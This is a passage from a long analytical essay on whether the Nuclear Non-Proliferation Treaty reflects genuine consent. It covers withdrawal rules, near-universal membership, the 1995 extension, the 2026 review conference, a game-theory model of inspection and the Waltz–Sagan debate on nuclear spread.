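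North Korea's exit therefore worked, at least for a government with a protector on the Security Council. The Council imposed heavy sanctions only after North Korea tested nuclear weapons. Nobody knows what would happen to a state that left the treaty and built no nuclear weapons.

Several governments have since tried to discourage withdrawal. The European Union proposed in 2005 that a departing state should keep its nuclear facilities under safeguards and stop using whatever it had acquired from abroad. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left, wanted the UN Security Council to rule in advance that any notice of withdrawal was a threat to international peace. He also offered a narrower version for states that the IAEA had already found in violation. Ford reports only one result, Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009. The resolution encouraged suppliers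 to seek the return of their goods from a state that withdraws and urged them to insist on permanent safeguards, but required neither.

A state that acquired a reactor by promising to use it peacefully has no good claim to use it for a bomb after leaving the treaty. Requiring the state to return the reactor takes away a benefit of membership but leaves it free to withdraw. If every withdrawal brings sanctions, however, defenders can no longer cite Article X as good evidence that members stay by choice.

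Ford accepts part of this. He sees "something anomalous" in changing the terms of exit after states have ratified, and he would not condemn an abandoned American ally that left because it faced invasion. (He cites the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion as saying that even using nuclear weapons would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake, but the court said it could not decide this.) But he would deter almost every other withdrawal, including by a state that thought the treaty unfair. It is awkward to tell critics that they are free to leave and then penalise them for leaving on those grounds. Many non-aligned governments oppose even measures that target only violators, because they already see the treaty as unjust and do not want it to become harder to leave.

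Critics can also point to the United States, which left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without facing sanctions. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that this treaty had only two parties and did not require notice to the Security Council. The legal distinction is sound, but nobody was in a position to punish the United States.

### Binding later generations

The Shah's government ratified the NPT for Iran in 1970 without asking the public. A revolution overthrew him in 1979, and most Iranians alive today were born after that. Under international law, Iran has remained the same party to the treaty. In this respect, its status as a non-nuclear-weapon state resembles one that people are born into.

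Defenders reply that constitutions, borders and public debts also outlive the people who agreed to them. They argue that a promise not to build nuclear weapons would be of little use to neighbouring states if it lapsed whenever a government fell. They add that each new government can leave the treaty, so by staying it renews the commitment. The 1995 extension gave members a chance to reconsider, but the majority made the decision, and a government that disagreed could only accept the decision or withdraw.

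The reply works only if leaving is a real option. In 1748, David Hume made a similar objection to the idea that people consent to a government by remaining in its territory. He wrote that a man carried aboard a ship asleep does not accept the captain's authority just because he fails to leap into the sea. A young Swiss citizen is better placed than Hume's passenger, since she can vote for a party that wants to leave the NPT. Black South Africans had no such vote under apartheid. Citizens of a dictatorship also lack that vote and had no say in the decision to join. For them, the appeal to consent means only that successive governments found membership convenient.

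### Hard bargaining and India's example

Defenders also answer complaints about pressure more broadly, arguing that states always bargain with unequal power. Countries that lose wars sign peace treaties, and countries that want to join the European Union accept rules that others wrote. If unequal power invalidated consent, few important treaties would count as voluntary. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the NPT as uniquely coercive, but it doesn't make a pressured government's consent more meaningful. Defenders who use it concede that consent to treaties is often weak, and where it is, they have to justify the terms on other grounds.

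Defenders also argue that staying out was an acceptable alternative for a country like India, which never joined and has not suffered much for it. The United States imposed sanctions after India's 1998 tests and lifted most of them in 2001. In 2008 the supplier states exempted India from their requirement of safeguards on all nuclear activities, which allowed it to buy reactors and fuel again. India is now one of the world's largest economies.

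India had a huge market and its own nuclear engineers, advantages few countries share, and it still spent about three decades largely cut off from nuclear trade. It regained access through an exemption that suppliers have not extended to Pakistan. *Eroding Multilateral Architecture and Nuclear Non-proliferation Regime*, by the Pakistani diplomats Ahmed and Khan, calls for non-discriminatory criteria for joining export-control groups. The exemption is also a problem for the defenders who cite it. If a state can refuse to join the treaty, build nuclear weapons and later buy reactors on special terms, governments that joined and kept their promise may reasonably ask what they received in return.

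## What near-universal membership shows

Pressure or convenience may explain why one government signed the NPT, but defenders of the treaty think it is harder to explain about 190 signatures that way. The members include rich and poor countries, democracies and dictatorships, and American allies and enemies, and only four states have never joined. Defenders argue that if five powers had imposed the treaty, many more governments would have refused to join and several would have left by now. They conclude that the members endorse the rules.

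### Ireland's proposal

Ireland, a neutral country without nuclear weapons, first brought the idea to the UN General Assembly in October 1958, asking only for a committee to study the dangers of nuclear weapons spreading to more states. Sokolski reports in *What Does the History of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Tell Us* that no NATO country was ready to endorse this, and Ireland withdrew the proposal two weeks later. The Irish foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed a new version in each of the next three years.

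Aiken thought it was unrealistic to expect an early agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, but he thought governments could at least stop the problem from growing. He compared a country's sudden acquisition of nuclear weapons to pushing a gun through a neighbour's window, and warned that the neighbours might attack to remove the threat. A small country with its own bomb could also start a nuclear war that drew in larger powers. Under his plan, the nuclear powers would keep control of their weapons, while all other countries would not acquire any and would accept inspections. Sokolski stresses that the plan included nothing else, as Ireland asked for no reactors in return and did not make the plan wait for superpower disarmament. Aiken denied that one-sided inspections would lower a country's prestige.

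The nuclear powers were less keen. The United States abstained in 1958, supported Ireland's 1959 version and objected to the 1960 one while it was promoting a shared NATO nuclear force. The Soviet Union opposed the 1959 version because it let the United States station nuclear weapons in Europe as long as they stayed under American control, but supported the 1960 version. On 4 December 1961 the General Assembly unanimously adopted the final version, Resolution 1665, which called on all states to work for an agreement along these lines.

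This history counts against the critics' claim that the superpowers invented the division and pressed it on everyone else. It is weaker evidence of support for the NPT itself, because opinion changed before the superpowers wrote their draft. In 1961 governments had agreed to a ban on proliferation for its own sake, but five years later many wanted something in exchange. Sokolski finds that by the mid-1960s smaller countries worried less about new nuclear powers and more about the arsenals of existing ones. India's representative said in 1966 that the dangers of proliferation "pale into the background" beside the arms race. Egypt's representative wanted the treaty to state what the nuclear powers would do with the weapons they already had.

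### The 1968 vote and the accession record

On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. The abstainers included India, France, Argentina, Brazil, Spain and 13 African states. All 25 states that voted against or abstained have since joined, except India.

Defenders can fairly cite that as evidence that the treaty won over its doubters. The votes in favour are less informative, because a vote in the Assembly committed states to nothing. Israel and Pakistan both voted for the resolution and have never joined the treaty.

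States joined in two main waves:

| Years | States joining |
| --- | --- |
| 1968–1969 | 22 |
| 1970s | 85 |
| 1980s | 29 |
| 1990s | 51 |
| Since 2000 | 4 |

These figures count each present-day state from its own first ratification or accession, and they include North Korea. Ireland ratified on the day the treaty opened for signature. France and China joined only in 1992, although the treaty's text had given them privileged status since 1968.

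Some of the growth came from new states rather than from existing states that changed their minds. The break-up of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia accounts for 21 of the 51 states that joined in the 1990s. Over the whole period, 21 states joined by declaring that they were continuing the membership of a predecessor or former colonial ruler. Tuvalu's government, for example, chose to take over a commitment that Britain had made, which is a smaller step than assessing the treaty afresh.

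### How the members extended the treaty in 1995

By 1995 members had twenty-five years' experience of the treaty, so their decision to extend it should be better evidence of approval than their decision to join. They could extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, and the votes of ninety of the 178 parties would decide the matter. Nine of the 178 had joined since January, including the Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau, Pacific states that the United States was responsible for defending.

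The United States lobbied around the world for an indefinite extension. Canada circulated a draft that eventually had 111 sponsors, well over a majority. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of twenty-five-year terms, which would have let members revisit the question. Mexico proposed combining an indefinite extension with commitments on disarmament.

Delegates also disagreed over whether to vote in secret. A secret ballot would have made it easier for a government to break a promise to Washington. The conference's president, the Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, feared that any split vote would damage the treaty. He negotiated a package with a smaller group of delegations, and on 11 May the conference adopted it without a vote. The decision on extension recorded that a majority supported it. Governments in the minority could therefore let it pass without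 claiming to agree, and Malaysia and several Arab states expressed their dissatisfaction afterwards.

Non-nuclear-weapon states obtained three things in the package. Review conferences would have more preparation and would examine more closely whether members were keeping their promises. A statement of principles set out goals for disarmament, including a nuclear test ban treaty by the end of 1996. A separate resolution, sponsored by the United States, Britain and Russia, called for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Arab governments had insisted on such a measure because Israel remained outside the treaty.

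The negotiations show that the non-nuclear members had some bargaining power and used it, but they received weaker promises than they gave. They agreed to a legally binding extension with no end date and received largely political commitments in return. They also gave up their best means of enforcing those commitments, the threat not to renew the treaty. Twenty years after the extension, the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposal for a meeting on the Middle East zone, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

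Singh goes too far in describing the extension as forced on the international community, given how many governments sponsored it. Defenders also go too far if they present it as unanimous approval. A secret ballot would have been better evidence of what governments thought.

### How much it costs to join

Near-universal membership in the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that states don't want more countries to have nuclear weapons, but not that they think the exemption for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states is fair. Most members were never likely to build nuclear weapons, so they might well have joined even if they thought the exemption was unfair.

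Many NPT members, including the Holy See, Monaco and Nauru, gave up nothing they could have used. About half the members have so little nuclear material that the IAEA suspends most of its routine inspection rules for them under an arrangement called a small quantities protocol, so even the unequal burden of inspection is light for them. The total of 190 or 191 members is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems that states would accept the restriction if it made them give up something they could use.

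The decisions of states that could have built a bomb are better evidence. Sweden ratified in 1970, West Germany and Italy in 1975, Japan in 1976 and Switzerland in 1977. Argentina and Brazil had spent years criticising the treaty as discriminatory while developing uranium enrichment outside it. They settled their nuclear rivalry around 1990 and set up a system for inspecting each other's plants. Argentina then joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. This is decent evidence that capable governments came to think membership worthwhile. But Brazil's Congress approved accession on the understanding that the nuclear powers would disarm, so it hardly endorsed a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

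A defender could add that even small states that can't build a bomb, such as Nauru, have a reason to want the restriction, because they could suffer from a war between countries that can. They would have the same reason under a treaty that exempted no country.

### American persuasion

The political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes much of the treaty's growth to the United States. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), she traces decades of American efforts to bring states into non-proliferation agreements through ordinary diplomacy, offers of help and sometimes pressure. She expects governments closely tied to the American-led order to need less persuading than those outside it. Her cases include Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba.

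Japan relied on the United States for protection and enriched uranium. It signed the treaty in February 1970 but did not ratify it until June 1976, partly because it wanted inspections no stricter than those agreed for Western Europe. Indonesia, an aid recipient with looser ties to Washington, signed three days before the treaty took effect and ratified it in 1979.

Egypt signed the treaty on the first day but held off ratifying it because Israel had not joined. It ratified in February 1981, when President Anwar Sadat wanted foreign power reactors, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States later that year. Washington had little to offer Cuba, which was under an American embargo. Cuba had long called the treaty discriminatory, and it still did when it joined in 2002.

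Persuading a state to join is different from forcing it to, and Egypt's ratification looks more like a trade than coercion. The American role still weakens the argument from numbers, because defenders can't treat each accession as a separate judgment on the treaty's merits if one government worked to obtain many of them. Cuba is a partial exception, which perhaps makes it better evidence than Japan.

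### Why members stay

In *Beyond Pessimism* (2015), nuclear policy researcher Liviu Horovitz disputes the recurring prediction that anger over disarmament will eventually bring the treaty down. He argues that members stay because the treaty serves them. On this view, their complaints about it at conferences are a poor guide to what they will do.

Horovitz and Gibbons can both be right. A government that joined to please the United States may later value its neighbours' promises, and would stay without pressure. Only one state has announced its withdrawal in half a century, which supports Horovitz, though the penalties for leaving may partly explain that record.

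Still, his argument does not refute the apartheid charge, because members can gain from staying in the treaty even if it divides benefits and burdens unfairly between nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states.

### The review conference of May 2026

On 22 May 2026 the eleventh review conference ended without an agreed outcome. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that this was the first time three conferences in a row had failed. The immediate cause was narrower than the loss of faith in the treaty that critics might infer. The conference works by consensus, so a few states can block a text that most could accept. Flatoff and Kimball report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

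Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes each of the three failures to a single regional dispute. The 2015 dispute was over the Middle East zone, and the 2022 dispute was over a Ukrainian nuclear power plant under Russian occupation. The 2026 deadlock between Washington and Tehran is little evidence of what Mexico or Malaysia thinks of the treaty.

Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the review conference's failure to reach consensus to the five nuclear-weapon states' resistance to serious talk of disarmament, as well as to the Iran war. The five disagreed about almost everything else, but Flatoff and Kimball found that they worked together to remove specific commitments on their own arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear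 Risks* (2026) lists what was removed or weakened between the first draft and the last, including the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. That principle bears directly on what the non-nuclear members thought they were agreeing to in 1995.

Ireland was among the disappointed, and it published a statement for a group that also includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, saying that the group had expected more flexibility from the nuclear-weapon states. Ireland had been the first country to propose stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, with no disarmament in return, but it was now complaining about the lack of disarmament.

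None of this amounted to a rejection of the treaty. Members repeatedly expressed general support for it during the conference, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out afterwards that their legal obligations remained in force. She also told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to assume others would keep their promises regardless. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, judges that follow-through on the treaty is weak despite strong verbal support.

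### Members of the nuclear ban treaty

Dissatisfied members have stayed in the treaty and pursued a separate ban on nuclear weapons. By May 2015, 107 states had endorsed a pledge to work towards filling the legal gap on prohibiting them, according to a disarmament campaigner interviewed in Common Dreams (2015). Two years later, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the ban treaty, which forbids nuclear weapons to all its members, with no privileged class. It took effect in January 2021 and now has more than seventy parties, none of them nuclear-armed.

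These states have also remained in the NPT. (The Cook Islands and Niue, two small parties to the ban treaty, never joined the NPT separately but consider themselves bound through New Zealand.) Supporters of the ban say they are carrying out Article VI rather than abandoning the NPT, and the ban treaty's preamble calls the NPT a cornerstone of disarmament and non-proliferation. Supporters take the ban's popularity as a sign that much of the NPT's membership rejects the division of states into two classes.

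Defenders of the NPT draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the governments that most dislike the inequality must find the NPT useful, because they have stayed in it even though an equal treaty is now available. These states' behaviour fits both accounts, since they evidently prefer the NPT to nothing but would also prefer rules that applied to everyone.

### Iran's debate over leaving

Iran has come closest to leaving since the conference. The United States and Israel attacked it on 28 February 2026, and by September its top security official was saying that a decision on withdrawal would depend on Washington's behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT* reports that legislators then registered ten proposals for leaving. According to Khatiri's *Iran considers leaving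 the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2026), a hardline group, the Paydari Front, called for withdrawal in October and objected to the treaty's division of states into haves and have-nots. It also argued that recent wars proved Iran needed nuclear weapons as a deterrent.

On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, urged the authorities to discuss withdrawing from the treaty. The foreign ministry answered that it had received no decision on withdrawal and that Iran still considered itself bound by the treaty, according to Fakti's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*. In early December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, repeated that Iran was not considering leaving.

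Some Iranians who want to stay in the treaty do not claim that it is fair. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, argues that withdrawing to build a bomb could invite more attacks before Iran had a working deterrent. Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است* reports that he calls this a strategic argument, not a moral defence of the existing order, whose double standards he considers serious and long-standing. In ABC Color's *Araqchí afirma que "existe un debate" en Irán* (2026), Araghchi says that belonging to the treaty did not protect Iran's nuclear programme.

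## The argument that states without nuclear weapons gain security

Liviu Horovitz argues that members stay in the NPT because it serves them. Defenders mainly argue that states giving up nuclear weapons, while five others keep them, gain protection from their neighbours. In the 1970s, Argentina had little reason to expect a nuclear attack from Washington or Moscow, but its neighbour and old rival Brazil had an ambitious nuclear programme. A Brazilian promise not to build a bomb, verified by inspectors, might have made Argentina safer than a bomb of its own, because Brazil would probably have responded by building one too.

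Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, is the best-known advocate of this argument. He chaired the US government's group on non-proliferation from 1977 to 1979, under President Carter. In *Maintaining a nonproliferation regime*, Nye (1981) observed that more than forty countries had nuclear technology but only a small fraction of them had built weapons, and he partly credited international rules and institutions. He disclosed in a note that he had been responsible for much of the policy he was discussing. In 1985 he addressed the complaint of discrimination in a *Foreign Policy* article, *NPT: The Logic of Inequality*. He argued that a state could sensibly accept unequal rules if the alternative was a world where all states were equally free to arm and in more danger.

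Nye was blunter in a television interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Joseph Nye, 1987* (1987). He said that worry about the superpowers' arsenals had a "symbolic element", whereas worry about a neighbour's was practical. In his account, a number of states had joined the treaty because they wanted their neighbours to stay non-nuclear and wanted inspectors there to check. But he expected support for the treaty to become hard to maintain if the superpowers did nothing to reduce their reliance on nuclear weapons.

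### Rivals who match each other

Some of Nye's evidence came from sales he had tried to stop. In the mid-1970s West Germany agreed to sell Brazil plants for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. Nye told his interviewer that Argentina then felt it had to keep up with Brazil and pressed ahead with its own reprocessing plant. Both countries were on their way to making weapons material.

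India and Pakistan went further. Nye recalled that Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, had vowed that his country would eat grass rather than let India alone have the bomb. France had agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. In July 1977 Nye showed a French official intelligence that Pakistan was seeking a weapon, and the French changed their minds about the sale. Pakistan then sped up its work on enrichment, using plans stolen from a European company. Nye thought this was inevitable after India's 1974 test. India tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its own weapons within three weeks.

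China's bomb had earlier helped push India towards its own, and Nye describes all three cases as a chain reaction. In *Is Nuclear Proliferation Back?*, Nye (2024) reports a similar fear about the Middle East, where many observers expect Saudi Arabia to follow quickly if Iran acquires nuclear weapons.

A state's first nuclear weapons may also fail to protect it, because its neighbours might attack to destroy them, as Frank Aiken had warned. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that was under IAEA safeguards. Nye thought the Israelis had acted too soon, since American intelligence had no sign that Iraq was misusing the reactor. But he saw a possible benefit in warning other governments that a slow approach to the bomb could provoke an attack. A government thinking of arming therefore faces several dangerous years before it has weapons that could survive a first strike.

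### A worked example

According to NuclearPolicy101's *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), the NPT's negotiators came to believe that any state could deter another with fairly few nuclear weapons, but that all states would be better off without them. A simple model shows how both beliefs can be true and how good inspectors need to be.

Suppose two rival states each decide whether to arm. The numbers are the value of each outcome to the state making the choice:

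| | Rival abstains | Rival arms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State abstains | 3 | 0 |
| State arms | 4 | 1 |

Without a treaty or inspectors, local rivals face the prisoner's dilemma that Verdier described. If its rival stays unarmed, a state gets 4 by arming and 3 by not arming. If its rival arms, it gets 1 by arming and 0 by not arming. Both states therefore arm and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if neither armed.

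Now suppose both states promise to abstain and admit inspectors, who catch a cheater with probability *p*. If they catch it, its rival arms too and the cheater gets 1; otherwise it gets 4. Cheating therefore yields 4(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 4 − 3*p*, on average, while keeping the promise yields 3. Abstaining is stable when 4 − 3*p* is less than 3, which is when *p* exceeds 1/3.

Inspectors who miss more than half of all cheats could still keep the peace between these two states. Nye similarly wrote in 1981 that safeguards need not be perfect to deter diversion, though the necessary chance of detection was debatable. He added that he knew of no significant diversion of material under IAEA safeguards.

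That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because *p* covers every route to a bomb, including plants that a government never declares. Iraq, an NPT member, ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Nye himself later cited North Korea and Libya as members that had cheated. The threshold also rises with the value of arming alone. If that were worth 7 instead of 4, *p* would have to exceed two-thirds. And the model assumes that the rival can catch up. If inspectors find a programme just before it produces a working bomb, the cheat may have several years' advantage before its rival has one.

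### Exposure to the states that keep their weapons

The model so far leaves out the existing nuclear powers, which are the reason for the apartheid charge. Suppose each unarmed state loses an amount *h* because one of these powers could threaten or invade it without fearing nuclear retaliation, and a state escapes this loss by arming. Keeping the treaty is now worth 3 − *h* and cheating is still worth 4 − 3*p*, so a state does better by complying only if *p* exceeds (1 + *h*)/3. If both rivals arm, each still gets 1, so the treaty is better than mutual arming only if *h* is below 2.

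| Loss from exposure (*h*) | Value of the treaty to each rival | Chance of detection needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | over 33% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | over 50% |
| 1 | 2 | over 67% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | over 83% |
| 2 | 1 | impossible |

The treaty can therefore benefit both rivals even though they resent the five nuclear-weapon states. But the more they fear those states, the better the inspectors have to be, and beyond a certain point no inspectors would be good enough.

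The assumption that a bomb removes the whole loss favors the critics. A first bomb, with no missile to carry it to Washington or Moscow, might remove only half of the loss. Then *p* only has to exceed (1 + *h*/2)/3, and the treaty beats mutual arming until *h* reaches 4. A state's exposure might even grow if its bomb made it a target.

Nobody can measure *h*, but it clearly varies a great deal from state to state. It is probably small for Switzerland, while for West Germany in 1968 it would have been large without American protection. Nye's word "symbolic" therefore fits the Swiss case much better than the German one.

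In a column for the Taipei Times (2005), Nye gave conditions under which he could imagine countries accepting unequal possession as moral. The nuclear-armed states should keep their weapons only for self-defence and take special steps to make their use less likely. The weapons should help to preserve the independence of all states and not serve imperial expansion. Arsenals should shrink as political conditions allow. Nye thought the NPT came close to meeting these conditions. In the model's terms, they are mostly conditions for keeping *h* low.

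Russia has since broken at least one of them by invading Ukraine while warning other governments of its nuclear arsenal. The United States and Israel, both nuclear-armed, attacked Iran in 2026. Neither has attacked North Korea since it tested a bomb, and Iranian hardliners concluded that nuclear weapons deter attack. The comparison is imperfect because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul long before the country had nuclear weapons. For Ukraine and Iran, *h* may now exceed the safety the treaty gives them from their non-nuclear neighbours. In 2022 Nye still maintained that all countries, which taken literally includes the five that keep their arsenals, would gain more in the long run from a strong non-proliferation regime than from nuclear weapons of their own.

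The argument also assumes that both rivals are bound by the same promise. In 1968 the treaty offered India no such promise from China. If China is armed whatever India does, India gets 0 in the model for abstaining and 1 for arming, so it should arm. Egypt faced a similar problem with Israel but eventually joined. The security argument therefore explains well why Brazil and Argentina might want a treaty, but it also gives India a respectable reason to refuse this one.

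### Why this does not justify the exemption

The example supports having a treaty over having none, at least while *h* is small, but it does not support dividing countries into two classes. If every country gave up nuclear weapons under inspection, *h* would disappear and each rival would get 3 instead of 3 − *h*. The security the rivals give each other comes entirely from their own promises, not from letting the United States or Russia keep warheads.

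Argentina and Brazil came close to showing that states can gain security from each other without granting either a special status. Their mutual inspections began on equal terms before either had joined the NPT, and made each safer from the other.

Nye replied in the 2005 column that the world cannot return to a time before the bomb. If every government promised to disarm, some might cheat, and he thought the successful cheats would probably be secretive authoritarian states. This is a serious problem, because hiding a few warheads would be easier for a country that has built thousands than building a first one would be for a beginner.

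Suppose, in the model, that an equal ban is worth 3 to a state if it holds, which has probability *q*, and 1 if it collapses into general arming. Its average worth is 1 + 2*q*, so it is better than the unequal treaty when *q* exceeds 1 − *h*/2. That threshold is 90 per cent for a state with an *h* of 0.2 and 50 per cent for a state with an *h* of 1. Two governments can therefore agree about the risk of cheating and still disagree about disarmament, because one has more to fear from the present arrangement.

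The five nuclear-weapon states were not offering an equal ban in 1968, so non-nuclear-weapon states such as Brazil or Sweden could not have had one by refusing to sign. Defenders can reasonably say that a state should accept the treaty when an equal ban is not on offer. But this defense relies on the five's refusal to disarm, which is part of what the critics complain about.

### Who gains most

Governments usually describe non-proliferation as a benefit to everyone. *The Nonproliferation Complex* (2013) compares it to drought prevention, as a cause few people object to. But some scholars think that even if every state benefits, the great powers gain more than the states that gave up nuclear weapons.

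The political scientist Matthew Kroenig asks why great powers resist some new nuclear states harder than others. He tests two explanations. The first is that great powers oppose their enemies' bombs and tolerate their friends'. The second is that a state opposes the spread of nuclear weapons to countries where it could otherwise use force. If the United States can land an army in a country, American threats carry less weight there once that country has a bomb, and any intervention could become a nuclear war. A state that could never have sent an army there loses little freedom of action. On the second explanation, the NPT mainly protects the freedom of action of strong states, above all the United States.

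Kroenig is explaining the motives of great powers, which doesn't show that other states gain little from the treaty. Kuwait had no means of projecting power when Iraq invaded it in 1990, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out the next year. If Iraq had already finished its secret nuclear weapons programme, the coalition might have hesitated, and Kuwait would have suffered most. Kuwait and Iran could both accept Kroenig's theory and still come to opposite views of the treaty, because a government gains from American forces being free to act if it expects them to rescue it and loses if it expects them to attack.

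*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, combines the interests of strong and weak states in a single model. It starts from two familiar accounts of the treaty. In the "grand bargain" account, states comply because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the "cartel" account, the superpowers force the rest to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither account is enough alone. A few states want the bomb even if others will then get it, and they will comply only if coerced. Coercion takes considerable resources, so the superpowers can sustain it only if most states comply without it.

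The willing states also depend on this coercion. In the worked example, a state that keeps its promise gets 3 if its neighbour does the same and 0 if the neighbour arms. If nobody restrains a determined neighbour, the state has good reason to arm too, and its other neighbours then face the same choice.

The superpowers also had to trust each other to some extent. If Washington had held back West Germany while Moscow helped an ally to arm, Moscow would have gained from American restraint. Coe and Vaynman think both governments became willing to cooperate after seeing how difficult nuclear-armed allies could be, as France was in NATO and China was for the Soviet Union. Their evidence comes from records of the NPT negotiations and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply.

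The reviewers in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), mostly found the article persuasive. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian in Rome, was the main sceptic. He thought the Soviet Union had always worried much more about Germany than about China, and that the superpowers began to cooperate because each could now destroy the other. If he is right, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was one part of their effort to steady a dangerous confrontation in Europe. Julia Macdonald asked what would happen to a system designed by two superpowers if the United States grew tired of enforcing it, and whether China would help.

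Enforcement has been uneven. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 over its enrichment programme. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and Washington needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, explained that the United States still objected to the nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Nye accepted the case for restoring aid but wished that Washington had tied it more clearly to nuclear restraint. The episode showed Pakistan's neighbours that the superpowers might put other priorities ahead of stopping its nuclear programme.

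A state like Argentina still benefits from the treaty if it gains 1 or 2 while the United States gains 10. But such unequal gains make it harder to describe the five nuclear-weapon states as doing the others a service. In the same forum, Maddux quotes the historian Francis Gavin, who argues that the United States opposes new nuclear powers out of its own interest and that any benefit to the world is a welcome by-product. If the strongest states gain most and needed everyone else's signature to do so, the others had grounds for asking for more in return.

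### Waltz's case for more nuclear states

All these arguments assume that two rivals with nuclear weapons are worse off than two without them. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz denied this in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He expected there would someday be ten, twelve or even eighteen nuclear states, and thought the world might be more peaceful if the number rose slowly.

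Waltz argues that states have to protect themselves because there is no world government, and that they go to war more readily when they expect to win with few losses. "Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?" he asks. He contrasts the Crimean War, which Britain and France entered carelessly in 1854 because they expected an easy victory over Russia, with the caution of Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

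Waltz also argues that nuclear weapons remove some of the reasons for fighting. A country that can punish any invader does not need extra territory as a buffer. Its threat to retaliate is also easier to believe, because a defender usually cares more about its own land than the attacker does. Waltz thinks many wars begin with guesses about who would win, and between nuclear powers neither side has to guess. He found it odd that people who had seen decades of peace among nuclear powers predicted disaster once more states had the weapons.

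In passages reproduced in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, Waltz later argued that even poor, weak states can "easily" build small nuclear forces that would survive an attack, and that they can deliver bombs by truck or small boat. He claimed that a few such weapons would deter the strongest power as well as thousands would.

In the worked example, Waltz would raise the value of mutual arming from 1 to some higher number, *m*. A state caught cheating would then get *m*, so *p* would have to exceed (1 + *h*)/(4 − *m*). With *m* at 2 and no exposure to other nuclear powers, inspectors must catch at least half of all cheats. With *m* at 3, no inspectors could make the treaty stable, because the threat that the rival will arm too no longer deters cheating. If Waltz is right, the NPT takes a source of safety away from most of its members, and Jaswant Singh's case was stronger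 than he claimed.

### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, debated Waltz in a joint book first published in 1995. He did not dispute that a sensible government would be terrified of nuclear war, but he argued that the military organisations that look after the weapons follow routines, protect their own interests and make mistakes.

Sagan argues that officers tend to see war as likely sooner or later, which makes them more willing to strike a rival before its arsenal is ready. Some senior American officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union in the early 1950s. Civilian leaders overruled them, but in a country run by its army there might be nobody to do so. He also argues that armed forces neglect to protect their own weapons. American bombers sat close together on vulnerable bases until civilian analysts pressed the air force to change its plans. Waltz's theory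 depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, and Sagan doubts that every new nuclear state would build them.

Sagan's last reason is the risk of accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had begun. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan doesn't find the caution of leaders in Washington and Moscow reassuring, because none of this resulted from their decisions.

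Nye makes a similar objection. He says that Waltz's view assumes perfect rationality, and calls it the "porcupine theory" because it predicts that nobody will attack a country covered in quills. He adds that more nuclear states would mean more places where terrorists might obtain a weapon, and that a group without territory is hard to deter.

India and Pakistan have provided some evidence, which Sagan and Waltz read differently. In 1999, a year after both countries tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and fought Indian forces for weeks around Kargil. Sagan took this as proof that nuclear weapons had not made Pakistan's army cautious. Waltz replied that the fighting stayed small. Both are right about the facts. Having the bomb can embolden a state to start a limited war, while its opponent is too worried to expand it.

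Macdonald reports that Mark Bell's research on Britain in the 1950s suggests a wider range of effects. Bell argues that a new nuclear state may become more aggressive, more independent of its allies, firmer under pressure or more willing to compromise. Hal Brands, another of the forum's reviewers, points out that Bell doesn't show that the bomb changed British policy in particular cases. Still, if some new nuclear states become bolder, Waltz can't assume that all of them will become careful.

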